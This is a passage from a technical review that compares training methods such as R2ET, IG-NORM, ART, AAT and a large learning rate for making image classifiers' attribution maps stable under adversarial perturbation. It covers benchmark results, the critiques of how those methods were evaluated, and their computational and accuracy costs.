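Raising the highest score by 0.1 therefore improves the training objective exactly as much as raising the score in place k by the same amount, although only the second change helps where swaps are likely. A variant called R2ET-mm compares the top k only with features just below the cutoff.

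### What the experiments found

Chen, Guo and colleagues tested R2ET on eight datasets. Adult, Bank and COMPAS are tables about people, with 16 to 28 features each. MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ROCT contain images, which in ROCT are medical scans of the eye. ADHD and BP contain brain networks with thousands of connections. Most maps were absolute input gradients, but on ROCT the scores were for 512 hidden units instead of pixels.

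The main attack lowers the same sum of gaps that training raises, while trying to keep the predictions unchanged. A second attack, which increases the Euclidean distance between the maps, was usually weaker. On ADHD, an ordinary network kept 81% of its top 50 features under the distance attack but only 46% under the main attack.

The table shows top-k intersection in percent after the ranking attack, with k = 8 for the three tabular datasets and usually 50 for the others. "Softplus" is an ordinary network with softplus in place of ReLU. The networks in the next two columns are each trained with only one of R2ET's two penalties.

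| Dataset | Ordinary | Softplus | Curvature only | Gaps only | R2ET | R2ET-mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6 | 97.4 | 87.1 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 87.8 |
| Bank | 83.0 | 95.4 | 78.4 | 100.0 | 80.4 | 75.1 |
| COMPAS | 84.2 | 99.5 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 82.1 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 85.7 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 77.1 | 67.3 | 75.0 | 78.0 |
| ROCT | 71.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 | 79.4 | 79.3 | 79.1 |
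| ADHD | 45.5 | 42.5 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 71.6 | 58.8 |
| BP | 69.4 | 68.7 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 73.8 |

Some version of R2ET came first on six of the eight datasets, but no single version did so consistently. Its lead over the best baseline was statistically significant on only three of the six (Bank, CIFAR-10 and ADHD). On COMPAS, softplus alone did best, and with k = 2 it kept 100% of the top features while R2ET kept 79%. On Adult, softplus was only 0.1 points behind. On Bank, the full version of R2ET did worse than no protection.

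The scores for the three tables are also high partly by chance. Two randomly chosen sets of 8 features out of 16 share half their members on average, so 84% on COMPAS is less impressive than it sounds.

Chen, Guo and colleagues suggest that the number of features explains the pattern. With few features, training can widen the gaps directly, and a curvature penalty counteracts this because it also shrinks the gaps. With many features, widening the gaps is not enough. They therefore recommend the gap term alone for small feature sets and both terms for large ones. In support of this, retraining ordinary networks with the gap term for at most ten passes through the data kept 98% to 100% of the top features on all three tables.

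On BP, the curvature penalty alone scored highest. The paper discounts this result because that network's AUC was about 4% lower than the others'. AUC measures classification quality, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. The same reasoning applies to R2ET's largest win, on ADHD, where its AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.77 for the ordinary network and 0.76 for the curvature penalty.

The comparison leaves out the losses of Ivankay, Singh, Sarkar, and Wang and Kong because they are slow to train. Its only adversarial training method used a quick single-step attack and often did worse than ordinary training. The results therefore do not show whether protecting gaps works better than aligning whole maps. R2ET's advantage also did not always extend to IG maps. On Adult, R2ET kept 54% of the top features in these maps, while the ordinary network kept 72%.

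Thickness seemed to predict which inputs were hard to attack. For R2ET on COMPAS, its correlation with the number of attack steps before the first swap was 0.89, compared with 0.06 for the size of the Hessian. But part of this correlation comes from how thickness was measured. The measurement used attacked inputs, and a pair of features that swaps late spends more of the line in its original order. When average thickness was measured under random noise instead, the correlation fell to 0.31.

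### Wide gaps and real dependence

A loss that rewards wide gaps may make a map overstate how much the network depends on its top features. The risk is easiest to see on MNIST and the brain networks, where Chen, Guo and colleagues scaled each map to sum to one. If a map covers n features and the top k hold a share T of the total, the gaps sum to nT − k. Training can then raise the gap term only by concentrating the map on k features, even if the network uses many more. Features that rank highest early in training by chance may also stay there, because the ranking comes from the network's own previous state.

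The wider gap is real in one sense, because training changes the network and the gradient correctly reports its sensitivity at that input. But sensitivity at one point can differ from dependence over a larger change. Take the function

f(x₁, x₂) = (0.1x₁ + 0.4x₁²) + (0.9x₂ − 0.4x₂²)

At (1, 1) the output is 1, and setting either feature to zero lowers it by 0.5, so by that test the two features matter equally. The gradient there is (0.9, 0.1), which makes the first feature look nine times as important. This misleading ranking is also stable, because no perturbation shorter than about 0.7 can reverse it.

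Chen, Guo and colleagues acknowledge the related worry that a model which robustly uses irrelevant features is not useful. In response, they show that the top 50 pixels of R2ET's maps on MNIST trace the digits, while those of an ordinary network do not. They also deleted the highest-scored features and recorded how the prediction changed. On MNIST, they had to remove 37% of the features to flip the ordinary network's prediction and 18% to flip R2ET's, which suggests that R2ET's top features matter more to its predictions. Results on other datasets were mixed. On Bank, the gaps-only network had perfectly stable top features, but flipping its prediction required removing 34% of the features, compared with 23% for the ordinary network.

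These tests check whether the top features matter, but not whether the gaps are the right size. In the two-feature example, deleting the top-ranked feature halves the output, so the map would appear to pass, even though deleting the other feature also halves it.

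## How much more stable do trained maps become under attack?

Researchers have tested most of the losses described so far in roughly the same way. They train a network, run IFIA on its IG maps for a set of test images, and report how much of each map stays the same. On a dataset of flower photographs, an ordinary network kept 8% of its top 1,000 pixels and a network trained with IG-SUM-NORM kept 66%, though one trained with adversarial training, which has no attribution term, kept 56%. Scores for the same training method on the same dataset can also differ by 30 points between papers.

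### The first benchmark

Chen and colleagues used four datasets, and later work broadly followed their setup. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST contain greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs, resized to 32 by 32, and Flower contains 17 kinds of flower at 128 by 128. Chen's team used a network with two convolutional layers for the greyscale images and a small ResNet, a common design for image classifiers, for the colour ones.

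Their attack was the top-k version of IFIA, with 50 steps on GTSRB and 100 on the other datasets. The results varied between runs because GPU calculations are not exactly repeatable, so they attacked each image three times and kept the result with the lowest Kendall correlation. They counted only images that the network classified correctly.

Sarkar and colleagues later tested their two regularizers, CACR and WACR, on the same datasets and network designs. Each cell below gives the top-k intersection in percent, then Kendall's correlation. The value of k is 1,000 for Flower and 100 for the other datasets.

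| Dataset | ε | Ordinary | Adversarial | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM | CACR + WACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 46.6 / 0.18 | 62.6 / 0.24 | 71.4 / 0.28 | 72.5 / 0.31 | 81.0 / 0.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 39.0 / 0.46 | 46.1 / 0.63 | 59.2 / 0.62 | 72.1 / 0.67 | 81.5 / 0.72 |
| GTSRB | 8/255 | 54.2 / 0.68 | 68.9 / 0.75 | 74.8 / 0.76 | 74.0 / 0.77 | 77.2 / 0.79 |
| Flower | 8/255 | 8.1 / 0.50 | 55.9 / 0.78 | 64.7 / 0.76 | 66.3 / 0.80 | 69.5 / 0.81 |

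Adversarial training alone provides 48 of the 58 points that IG-SUM-NORM gains over ordinary training on Flower, but only 7 of 33 on Fashion-MNIST, so Fashion-MNIST offers the strongest evidence here for using an attribution loss. IG-SUM-NORM is consistently better than adversarial training, as Chen and colleagues say of their models, but IG-NORM has a slightly lower Kendall correlation than adversarial training on both Fashion-MNIST and Flower.

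The starting points differ partly because the attack is stronger on some datasets than on others. Chen and colleagues observed that IFIA is not very effective on images as small as those in GTSRB when ε is 8/255, and that it works on MNIST only because ε is much larger there. On Flower, the ordinary network's 8% overlap is close to chance. If the map has one score per pixel position, the top 1,000 pixels are 6% of the total, so two unrelated maps would share about 6% of their top pixels.

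The MNIST networks show the opposite combination, a fairly stable top 100 with a low Kendall correlation. Black pixels probably cause this. They match IG's baseline, so they all score zero in the clean map. The attack can raise them by up to 0.3, which gives many of them nonzero scores and breaks the ties between them. This can lower Kendall's correlation even if the pixels in the digit's strokes keep their ranks.

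Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Flower has only 136 test images, of which the IG-SUM-NORM network classified about 112 correctly. If the scores of individual images have a standard deviation of 15 points, their average has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the 3-point gap between the last two columns could easily be noise. Sarkar and colleagues also call their scores medians, while Chen and colleagues call theirs averages. Yet the first, second and fourth columns of scores are identical in the two papers, so the table may compare medians with averages.

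### ART on larger networks

Singh and colleagues used nearly the same attack, with ε at 8/255 throughout, but much larger networks. Most were WideResNet-28-10, a ResNet with 28 layers, ten times as wide as in the basic design. They also added two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. SVHN contains images of house numbers from Google Street View, and they used a smaller WideResNet for it.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | ART |
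|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.3 / 0.49 | 69.0 / 0.72 | 92.9 / 0.92 |
| SVHN | 60.4 / 0.57 | 39.7 / 0.56 | 61.4 / 0.73 |
| GTSRB | 68.7 / 0.76 | 86.1 / 0.88 | 92.0 / 0.89 |
| Flower | 38.2 / 0.56 | 80.8 / 0.84 | 79.8 / 0.85 |

ART did best on CIFAR-10, where its top-100 intersection was 24 points higher than adversarial training's. It stayed ahead there when Singh and colleagues varied ε from 2/255 to 12/255, and its scores varied least from image to image. But on Flower, adversarial training had a slightly higher top-k intersection.

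On SVHN, adversarial training lowered the top-k intersection by 21 points compared with ordinary training, and ART raised it by only 1. Singh and colleagues do not explain these odd results. The drop is at least a counterexample to the idea that adversarial training always makes maps more stable, although Kendall's correlation barely changed.

They also tried the targeted attack of Dombrowski and colleagues on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the IG map of another randomly chosen image as each target. The ART network kept 71% of its top pixels, with a Kendall correlation of 0.65. The adversarially trained network kept 32%, with a correlation of 0.36. ART's lead was larger than under IFIA, but both networks did much worse. Since attributional robustness is about the worst case, this suggests that the IFIA scores are too optimistic. However, some of the extra damage could come from larger changes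 to the image, because the targeted attack in its original form has no fixed ε.

When Singh and colleagues added the classification loss to the search for perturbed training images, ART's adversarial accuracy improved, but its top-k intersection on CIFAR-10 fell from 93% to 74%. That was only about 5 points higher than with adversarial training.

### AAT, AdvAAT and IGR

Ivankay and colleagues tested their correlation losses with a seven-step version of IFIA and averaged the results of three runs. They used k = 50 for the two MNIST datasets, 100 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 300 for Restricted ImageNet.

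| Dataset | ε | Ordinary | Adversarial | AAT | AdvAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 43 / 0.10 | 52 / 0.19 | 76 / 0.72 | 77 / 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 43 / 0.20 | 71 / 0.58 | 80 / 0.82 | 81 / 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 17 / −0.02 | 66 / 0.66 | 86 / 0.70 | 90 / 0.71 |
| GTSRB | 0.03 | 39 / 0.19 | 72 / 0.64 | 75 / 0.79 | 84 / 0.80 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 8 / 0.20 | 81 / 0.78 | 91 / 0.78 | 90 / 0.79 |

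Restricted ImageNet has the most realistic photographs of any dataset in these comparisons. Ivankay and colleagues trained every network for it themselves, including the ART network. Adversarial training raised the top-k intersection from 8% to 81%, and the three attribution losses added 9 to 11 points. ART reached 92%, with a Kendall's correlation of 0.86. AAT and AdvAAT left Kendall's correlation almost unchanged, which fits the tendency of a Pearson-based loss to protect the top of the ranking more than the rest. The same pattern holds on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST, where Kendall's correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

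Ivankay and colleagues tested their networks with a short attack of seven steps and used the same settings in training. A network might therefore learn to withstand that particular attack without having stable maps everywhere in the ball. However, the attack did more damage to ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB than the 50-step attack of Singh and colleagues did, although the network designs also differed.

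In 2024, Wang and Kong evaluated IGR, the cosine loss, by comparing four training methods on the same network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They limited the perturbation's Euclidean length rather than the change to each pixel.

| Training | Top-k intersection | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 0.17 |
| TRADES | 68% | 0.50 |
| IG-NORM | 71% | 0.51 |
| IGR | 84% | 0.78 |

IG-NORM beat TRADES, which has no attribution term, by less than 3 points, while IGR beat TRADES by 16. However, in this table and most of the others, the winning method's inventors ran the comparison.

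### One method, three scores

Three of these benchmarks include GTSRB with the same k and almost the same ε, yet their GTSRB scores for the two standard training methods differ widely.

| Benchmark | Network | Attack steps | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG-NORM paper | Small ResNet | 50 | 54 / 0.68 | 69 / 0.75 |
| ART paper | WideResNet-28-10 | 50 | 69 / 0.76 | 86 / 0.88 |
| AAT paper | ResNet | 7 | 39 / 0.19 | 72 / 0.64 |

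An ordinary network's top-k intersection ranges from 39% to 69%, a wider gap than that between most pairs of methods. This matters more because several papers copied their competitors' published figures instead of rerunning the methods. Singh and colleagues took the GTSRB scores for IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM, 75% and 74%, from the earlier paper and listed them beside their own 86% for adversarial training. In that table, the two attribution losses appear to do worse than the method they were meant to improve on. But on the small ResNet, where Chen and colleagues had tested all three, both losses beat adversarial training by 5 or 6 points.

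Network size seems to explain much of the difference. Sarkar and colleagues tested their regularizers on both the small ResNet and the larger WideResNet-28-10. With the larger network, top-k intersection rose from 70% to 96% on Flower and from 77% to 92% on GTSRB. They attributed the improvement to the network's size, though its training settings also differed.

The shift is similar for other methods. Moving from the first benchmark to the second raised Flower scores by 30 points for ordinary training and 25 for adversarial training, compared with 26 for the regularizers of Sarkar and colleagues. If IG-SUM-NORM also gained 25 points, it would score about 91% on Flower, above ART's 80%. None of these papers tests IG-SUM-NORM on the second benchmark, so we can't tell from the copied figures which loss is better.

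Ivankay and colleagues also copied some figures, which they marked with asterisks. Their CIFAR-10 table lists ART at 93% and AAT at 86%, but the ART figure comes from a setup in which an ordinary network scored 40%, compared with 17% in their own setup.

A fairer comparison subtracts the score for adversarial training in the same setup from each method's score. The table below shows this difference for top-k intersection, in percentage points. The baseline is TRADES for IGR and for IG-NORM on CIFAR-10.

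| Dataset | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM | CACR + WACR | ART | AAT | AdvAAT | IGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +9 | +10 | +18 | 0 | +24 | +25 | |
| Fashion-MNIST | +13 | +26 | +35 | −23 | +9 | +10 | |
| CIFAR-10 | +3 | | | +24 | +20 | +24 | +16 |
| SVHN | | | | +22 | | | |
| GTSRB | +6 | +5 | +8 (small), +6 (large) | +6 | +3 | +12 | |
| Flower | +9 | +10 | +14 (small), +15 (large) | −1 | | | |
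| Restricted ImageNet | | | | +11 | +10 | +9 | |

Nearly all the differences are positive, so attribution losses usually add stability beyond adversarial training. The table does not support a ranking of the losses, because ART and AdvAAT are level on CIFAR-10 but ART falls far behind on the two MNIST datasets, and the regularizers of Sarkar and colleagues have no results on CIFAR-10 or Restricted ImageNet.

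Subtracting the adversarial training score does not make results fully comparable either. On Fashion-MNIST, AdvAAT and the regularizers of Sarkar and colleagues both reached about 81%, but AdvAAT gained 10 points over a baseline of 71%, while the regularizers gained 35 points over a baseline of 46%. The two setups differ in k and in the number of attack steps, and it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

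### Starting weights and attack settings

Even within one setup, the score depends on the random weights from which training starts. Ivankay and colleagues trained MNIST networks with seven different methods for choosing those weights and attacked their saliency maps. (Scores for saliency maps are lower than for IG, so only the spread matters here.)

| Training | Accuracy | Top-50 intersection | Kendall |
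|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.8–99.2% | 9–27% | 0.03–0.20 |
| Adversarial | 98.8–99.1% | 11–40% | 0.01–0.55 |
| AAT | 98.3–98.9% | 30–39% | 0.18–0.28 |

The adversarially trained networks were almost equally accurate, but their top-50 intersection ranged from 11% to 40%. The range was much narrower with AAT, which had a higher top-50 intersection than adversarial training with six of the seven methods and a higher Kendall correlation with five. A researcher who trained one network of each kind could therefore have made an unlucky choice and found that adversarial training gave more stable maps.

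The strength of the attack depends on β, the smoothing parameter Ivankay and colleagues use to approximate second derivatives. For a ReLU whose input is 1, the approximation is about 0.2 with β = 1 and 0.0005 with β = 10. With β = 50 it is effectively zero, so only units whose inputs are very close to zero can affect the search. A very small β does not help either, because the approximation never exceeds β/4. When Ivankay and colleagues varied β for an ordinary MNIST network, its top-k intersection changed considerably.

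The β that gives the strongest attack could differ between networks, since it depends on how large the values inside each one are. Using a single β could then mean a strong attack on one network and a weak one on another. Because the aim is to find the worst case, it would be sensible to attack each network with several values of β and report the lowest score, much as Chen and colleagues did with their three runs.

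### What should count as a change?

The standard measures can also exaggerate a change in the map. Kamath and colleagues argued at the AAAI conference in 2024 that these measures penalize small spatial shifts too heavily. If the top 50 pixels form a vertical line one pixel wide and the attack moves it one pixel to the right, the top-50 intersection falls from 100% to 0%, the same score as if the line had moved to the opposite edge of the picture. If the top 100 pixels instead form a 10 by 10 square, the same shift lowers the top-100 intersection only to 90%.

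A person looking at the heatmaps would probably notice neither shift. In the random-noise control of Ghorbani and colleagues, most of the top pixels changed but the overall shape largely did not, which fits this criticism. The criticism also means that training could raise the score by making maps blockier, without making the highlighted region look any more stable. A measure that gave partial credit for nearby pixels would separate the two effects.

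Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) raised a more basic objection in *Rethinking Robustness*. They argued that a network can respond quite differently to two images whose pixels are close, so the images should not necessarily have similar maps. (This is Anu Singh, not Mayank Singh, who led the work on ART.) In one of their examples, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel caused a network to misclassify about half the noisy copies of an image, and noise of at most 0.06 caused it to misclassify 85%. Even if the predicted class stays the same, its score may drop sharply, and then the map ought to change, as completeness requires for IG.

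Kiourti and colleagues therefore call two inputs similar only if their scores for the predicted class also differ by no more than a tolerance δ. To find such inputs, they train a separate image generator for each test image. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average Euclidean distance between the test image's map and the maps of the generated images.

Kiourti and colleagues compared attribution methods on well-trained networks and on networks deliberately trained too briefly. Under an older sensitivity measure, IG was the least robust method on a CIFAR-10 network with 84% accuracy, but the fourth most robust on one with 57% accuracy. Under OSR, the methods came in the same order on both networks. They take this consistency as a sign that OSR measures the attribution method and not the network.

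At least some of this apparent robustness may come from the distance measure. Euclidean distance depends on the size of the scores, so a method that produces small scores could look robust on any network. A measure that ignores differences between networks would not be useful for studying training, because training changes the network. Kiourti and colleagues did not test any networks trained with an attribution loss.

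Their objection still matters when two trained networks differ in how easily their predictions change. The IFIA of Ivankay and colleagues stops as soon as the predicted class changes, so an attack on a network with fragile predictions could end early and make its maps appear stable. AAT networks are the most likely to benefit from this, since their adversarial accuracy is close to zero on most datasets. On MNIST, however, AdvAAT's predictions are much more robust than AAT's, yet their stability scores are almost the same, so early stopping probably does not explain AAT's results there.

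The targeted attack on ART is closer to the comparison Kiourti and colleagues want, because it is also designed to keep the network's outputs fixed. Differences in how far the class scores moved are therefore unlikely to fully explain ART's large lead over adversarial training in that test.

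## What does the training cost, and is there a cheaper way?

Making attributions more stable takes extra computing time and usually lowers accuracy. On MNIST, the published settings for IG-NORM require 450 input gradients per image for every weight update, while ordinary training runs each image forward and backward through the network once. On CIFAR-10, AAT lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 73.7%. In May 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues reported that a much larger learning rate also made gradient maps harder to change, with no extra computation per update. They did not compare it with IG-NORM, ART or AAT.

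### Why the losses need second derivatives

An attribution loss already contains an input gradient, so training has to take the derivative of a derivative. A network with a single unit is enough to see the difficulty:

f(x) = v · ReLU(wx + b)

Where the unit is active, the input gradient is vw, which training can differentiate with respect to w to get v. In a deep network, this requires backpropagating through the first backpropagation while keeping all its intermediate values in memory.

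The attack step uses the derivative of vw with respect to x, which is zero. The gradient changes only at the kink, x = −b/w, where it jumps between 0 and vw. Moving x across the kink would change the map completely, but a zero derivative doesn't indicate which direction to move x. The weight update has a similar problem. Changing b could move the kink further from the training image and make the map more stable, but the derivative of vw with respect to b is also zero.

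Softplus, log(1 + exp(βz))/β, replaces ReLU's kink with a curve, so the second derivative is no longer zero. With β = 50, the value Singh and colleagues used for ART, the few units whose inputs are close to zero get a strong signal and the rest get almost none. This may be one reason training with these losses is unstable.

ART computes its alignment loss on the softplus version of the network and its classification loss on the ReLU version. A small β makes the two versions noticeably different, so the alignment loss trains the maps of a different network from the one being trained to classify. A very large β makes most second derivatives vanish. Consistent with this, Singh and colleagues found that ART's stability on CIFAR-10 first rose with β and then fell.

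Mehrpanah and colleagues avoided softplus by attributing the logarithm of the predicted probability instead of the class score. The log-probability is a curved function of the class scores, so its second derivatives are not zero even in a ReLU network. The same applies to IG-NORM, which attributes the classification loss. But this curvature shrinks as the network becomes confident. With two classes, it is proportional to p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The curvature also gives no information about where the ReLU kinks are.

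### Counting the gradients

An IG map with *m* path segments takes *m* input gradients. An *a*-step search recomputes the map at every step, and the weight update requires it once more, for a total of (*a* + 1)·*m* gradients. With 10 segments and 7 steps, that is 80 gradients per image, and training has to differentiate each of them again.

Chen and colleagues used fewer segments in the attack than in the weight update. The table gives the number of input gradients per image in one update, under their settings and ART's.

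| Training | Dataset | Attack | Weight update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG-NORM, IG-SUM-NORM | MNIST | 40 × 10 | 50 | 450 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 20 × 10 | 50 | 250 |
| | GTSRB, Flower | 7 × 5 | 50 | 85 |
| ART | All | 3 × 2 | 2 | 8 |

ART needs much less computation because it computes the gradient at one point instead of along a path. It needs two gradients each time, one for the correct class and one for the runner-up. AAT is closer to IG-NORM in computation. It uses seven attack steps and compares two complete IG maps, so with 10 segments it would take 70 gradients for the search and 20 for the weight update.

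Adversarial training also has an inner search, which Chen and colleagues run for 40 steps on MNIST and 7 on GTSRB. But each step computes only one gradient, which training never differentiates again. Much of IG-NORM's extra computation therefore comes from the integration path and the second derivatives rather than the search itself.

IG-NORM also trained for more updates. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues used 100,000 updates for the IG-NORM network and 25,000 for the ordinary one. Over the whole run, IG-NORM needed about 1,800 times as many gradients, not counting the second differentiation. This was still feasible because MNIST is small and the network had only two convolutional layers, but the same ratio would make training a large model impractical.

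Gradient counts are only a rough guide to running time. A GPU can process all the segments of one path in parallel, but each attack step can start only after the previous one finishes. This may be why Chen and colleagues found that the attack took up most of the training time, although on GTSRB and Flower it used fewer gradients than the weight update. Parallel processing also takes memory. With 50 segments and a batch of 16 flower photographs, the weight update processes 800 images at once. Chen and colleagues spread their experiments over multiple GPUs, and Ivankay and colleagues trained each of their models on six.

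Tuning multiplies the computation, because every penalty weight and every value of m that researchers try requires another training run. Fewer segments than the chosen 50 might have been enough. With m = 20 in the weight update, Chen and colleagues' IG-NORM network on MNIST kept 70.8% of its top 100 pixels, almost as many as with m = 50. Using 20 segments would cut the total on Flower from 85 gradients to 55, but on MNIST only from 450 to 420, because the attack accounts for most of the gradients there.

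Several of the later losses reduce computation in other ways. Wang and Kong reuse the perturbed image that adversarial training has already found, while R2ET and Joo and colleagues' loss don't require a search for the worst perturbation.

### What happens to accuracy

The table gives percent accuracy on unperturbed test images. Each row compares networks within one paper. ART's Restricted ImageNet result comes from Ivankay and colleagues, who trained that network themselves.

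| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | Attribution loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.9 | 85.7 | IG-NORM 85.1, IG-SUM-NORM 85.4 |
| GTSRB | 98.6 | 97.6 | IG-NORM 97.0, IG-SUM-NORM 95.7 |
| Flower | 86.8 | 83.8 | IG-NORM 85.3, IG-SUM-NORM 82.4 |
| SVHN | 95.7 | 92.8 | ART 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (WideResNet) | 95.3 | 87.3 | ART 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet) | 89.9 | 80.3 | AAT 73.7, AdvAAT 72.2 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 89.1 | 80.0 | AAT 88.4, AdvAAT 80.2, ART 82.3 |

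Chen and colleagues describe their losses in accuracy as very small. On Flower, accuracy fell from 86.76% to 82.35% with IG-SUM-NORM, a difference of only six photographs in a test set of 136. The GTSRB result is more reliable because its test set has 12,630 images. The share of misclassified signs there tripled, from 1.4% to 4.3%, which may count as small for some applications but not for others.

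ART was more accurate than adversarial training in every comparison by Singh and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 95.26% to 89.84% with ART and to 87.32% with adversarial training. They also trained a deeper network, ResNet-50, to tell apart 200 bird species. Its accuracy fell from 81.1% to 77.5% with ART and to 70.3% with adversarial training.

AAT's effect on accuracy ranges from slight to severe. On Restricted ImageNet, accuracy fell by 0.7 points, from 89.1% to 88.4%, while the share of top pixels that survived an attack rose from 8% to 91%. This is the best trade-off in any of these benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, training with the same loss lowered accuracy by 16 points and left the network less accurate than adversarial training did, even though AAT computes its classification loss on clean images. The drop must therefore come from the constraint on the maps or from the difficulty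 of optimizing it. The perturbations on CIFAR-10 were three times as large as on Restricted ImageNet, and λ was 2.0 instead of 1.5. No experiment separates the effects of these factors from those of the difference in datasets.

Within a single setup, a larger λ generally increases stability but lowers accuracy. For ART on CIFAR-10, stability stopped improving once λ passed about 0.75, while accuracy kept falling. The penalties Singh and colleagues compared show a similar tradeoff. Accuracy was above 91% with the two less effective penalties, which penalize the change in the gradient or its Euclidean distance from the image, and between 89% and 90% with the more effective cosine and triplet losses.

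### Why a large learning rate might flatten the network

The learning rate, η, sets how far each update moves the weights. Suppose the loss near its minimum is ½sw², where w is a single weight and s is the sharpness, or curvature, of the minimum. The gradient is sw, so one update turns w into (1 − ηs)w. The weight moves closer to the minimum with each update if s is below 2/η, but overshoots by more each time and moves away if s is above 2/η. Training can therefore settle in minima with a sharpness of up to 400 when η = 0.005, but only up to 4 when η = 0.5.

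Researchers call the regime close to this limit the edge of stability. Mehrpanah and colleagues start from an earlier theorem about stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training algorithm, which updates the weights using small random batches of data. By this theorem, the total sharpness in the weights is at most 2/η for a squared-error loss at any minimum where SGD can remain.

Attribution maps, however, depend on how the network responds to changes in its input. For the simplest network, z = wx, the two are easy to connect. A small change in w changes z by x times as much, and a small change in x changes z by w times as much. It follows that

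(∂z/∂x)² · (x²/w²) = (∂z/∂w)²

For a deep network, an existing result gives an inequality of the same form, with a factor c(x) that adds up one term for each layer. Combining the two results gives roughly

input curvature ≤ 2 / (η · c(x))

The factor c(x) is large when the values entering the layers are large compared with the weights and with those values' sensitivity to the input. If c(x) doesn't fall as the learning rate η rises, raising η from 0.005 to 0.5 lowers the bound by a factor of at least 100.

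The argument assumes that

- training uses a constant learning rate and has nearly converged to a stable minimum
- the loss has second derivatives with respect to both weights and inputs
- c(x) stays level or grows as the learning rate increases.

It also approximates the curvature with a term built from first derivatives, an approximation that works best when the network fits its data well and is confident. The conclusion is about averages over the randomness of training, so an individual run can show the opposite. It does not cover optimizers such as Adam, which adapt the step size for each weight.

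In a small MNIST network, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that c(x) did increase with the learning rate. The maps also became less sensitive well before training converged, so the effect seems to extend beyond the theorem's conditions.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the argument has two gaps. First, lowering the upper limit on curvature does not necessarily lower the curvature itself. If the limit is 400 at the smaller learning rate and 4 at the larger one, the actual curvatures could be 2 and 3, so the network trained at the larger rate would be more curved. The proof works only if the limits are about equally tight at both learning rates, which it does not establish. Second, the approximate curvature mostly measures the size of the input gradient. Joo and colleagues had pointed out that a network can shrink its gradients without making their direction more stable, and the direction determines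 a rescaled heatmap. The theory makes the effect plausible, but the evidence for it comes from experiments.

### Results on Imagenette

In their main experiments, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained ResNet-50s and vision transformers on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from them. They trained each network from scratch until its training loss reached a set level, so that the networks they compared fit the training data about equally well.

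To measure sensitivity, they scaled the clean and attacked maps to length one and took the distance between them, minus a very small penalty for changes in the network's outputs. A value of 0 means the map's direction did not change, about 1.4 means the maps are perpendicular, and 2 means they are reversed. They averaged this value over 500 images.

Most of the alternatives in their comparison change either the loss or the activation function:

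- **Smooth activation from the start** trains the network with a smooth function instead of ReLU. The ResNet uses softplus, and the transformer uses a similar function called GELU.
- **Smooth activation afterwards** trains with ReLU and swaps in the same smooth function at the end.
- **Explicit curvature regularization** penalizes the size of the input gradient of the log-probability.
- **Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM)** moves the weights a short way in the direction that most increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours flat valleys.

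The table gives accuracy and then sensitivity, for which lower is better. Costs are relative to ordinary training.

| Training | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | Cost per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 77% / 0.61 | 67% / 0.11 | 1 |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75% / 0.10 | 63% / 0.07 | 1 |
| Smooth activation afterwards | 10% / 0.00 | 59% / 0.06 | 1 |
| Explicit curvature regularization | 84% / 0.11 | 74% / 0.08 | about 4 |
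| Adversarial training | 78% / 0.21 | 68% / 0.08 | about 2 |
| SAM | 79% / 0.30 | 66% / 0.10 | about 2 |
| Large learning rate | 83% / 0.10 | 73% / 0.07 | 1 |

For ResNet-50, raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 lowered sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10, or roughly from 35° to 6° in the angle between the maps. Accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. Explicit regularization did about as well on both measures but took about four times as long. Low sensitivity is not enough on its own. When softplus was swapped in afterwards, the ResNet's maps hardly moved, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

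A single large learning rate made the vision transformer's training unstable, so Mehrpanah and colleagues used 0.1 for most of the network and 0.01 for the final classification layer. The gain was smaller, partly because the ordinary transformer's sensitivity was already low.

Explicit regularization is the method most closely related to the attribution losses. It is a form of input-gradient regularization, which Chen and colleagues had derived as a special case of IG-NORM with a single path segment and no search. It requires four times the computation even though it is about the simplest member of that family, and the full IG-NORM loss requires far more.

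### How strong is the comparison?

Mehrpanah and colleagues chose a low baseline learning rate because several of the alternatives diverged at higher ones. Many ordinary networks are trained at higher rates. Singh and colleagues started their ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 0.1, twenty times higher, and it kept only 40% of its top 100 pixels under IFIA, while ART kept 93% in the same setup. This does not contradict the Imagenette result, because they later reduced the rate in steps and used a different network and test. But it suggests that a fairly high learning rate alone is not enough to match ART.

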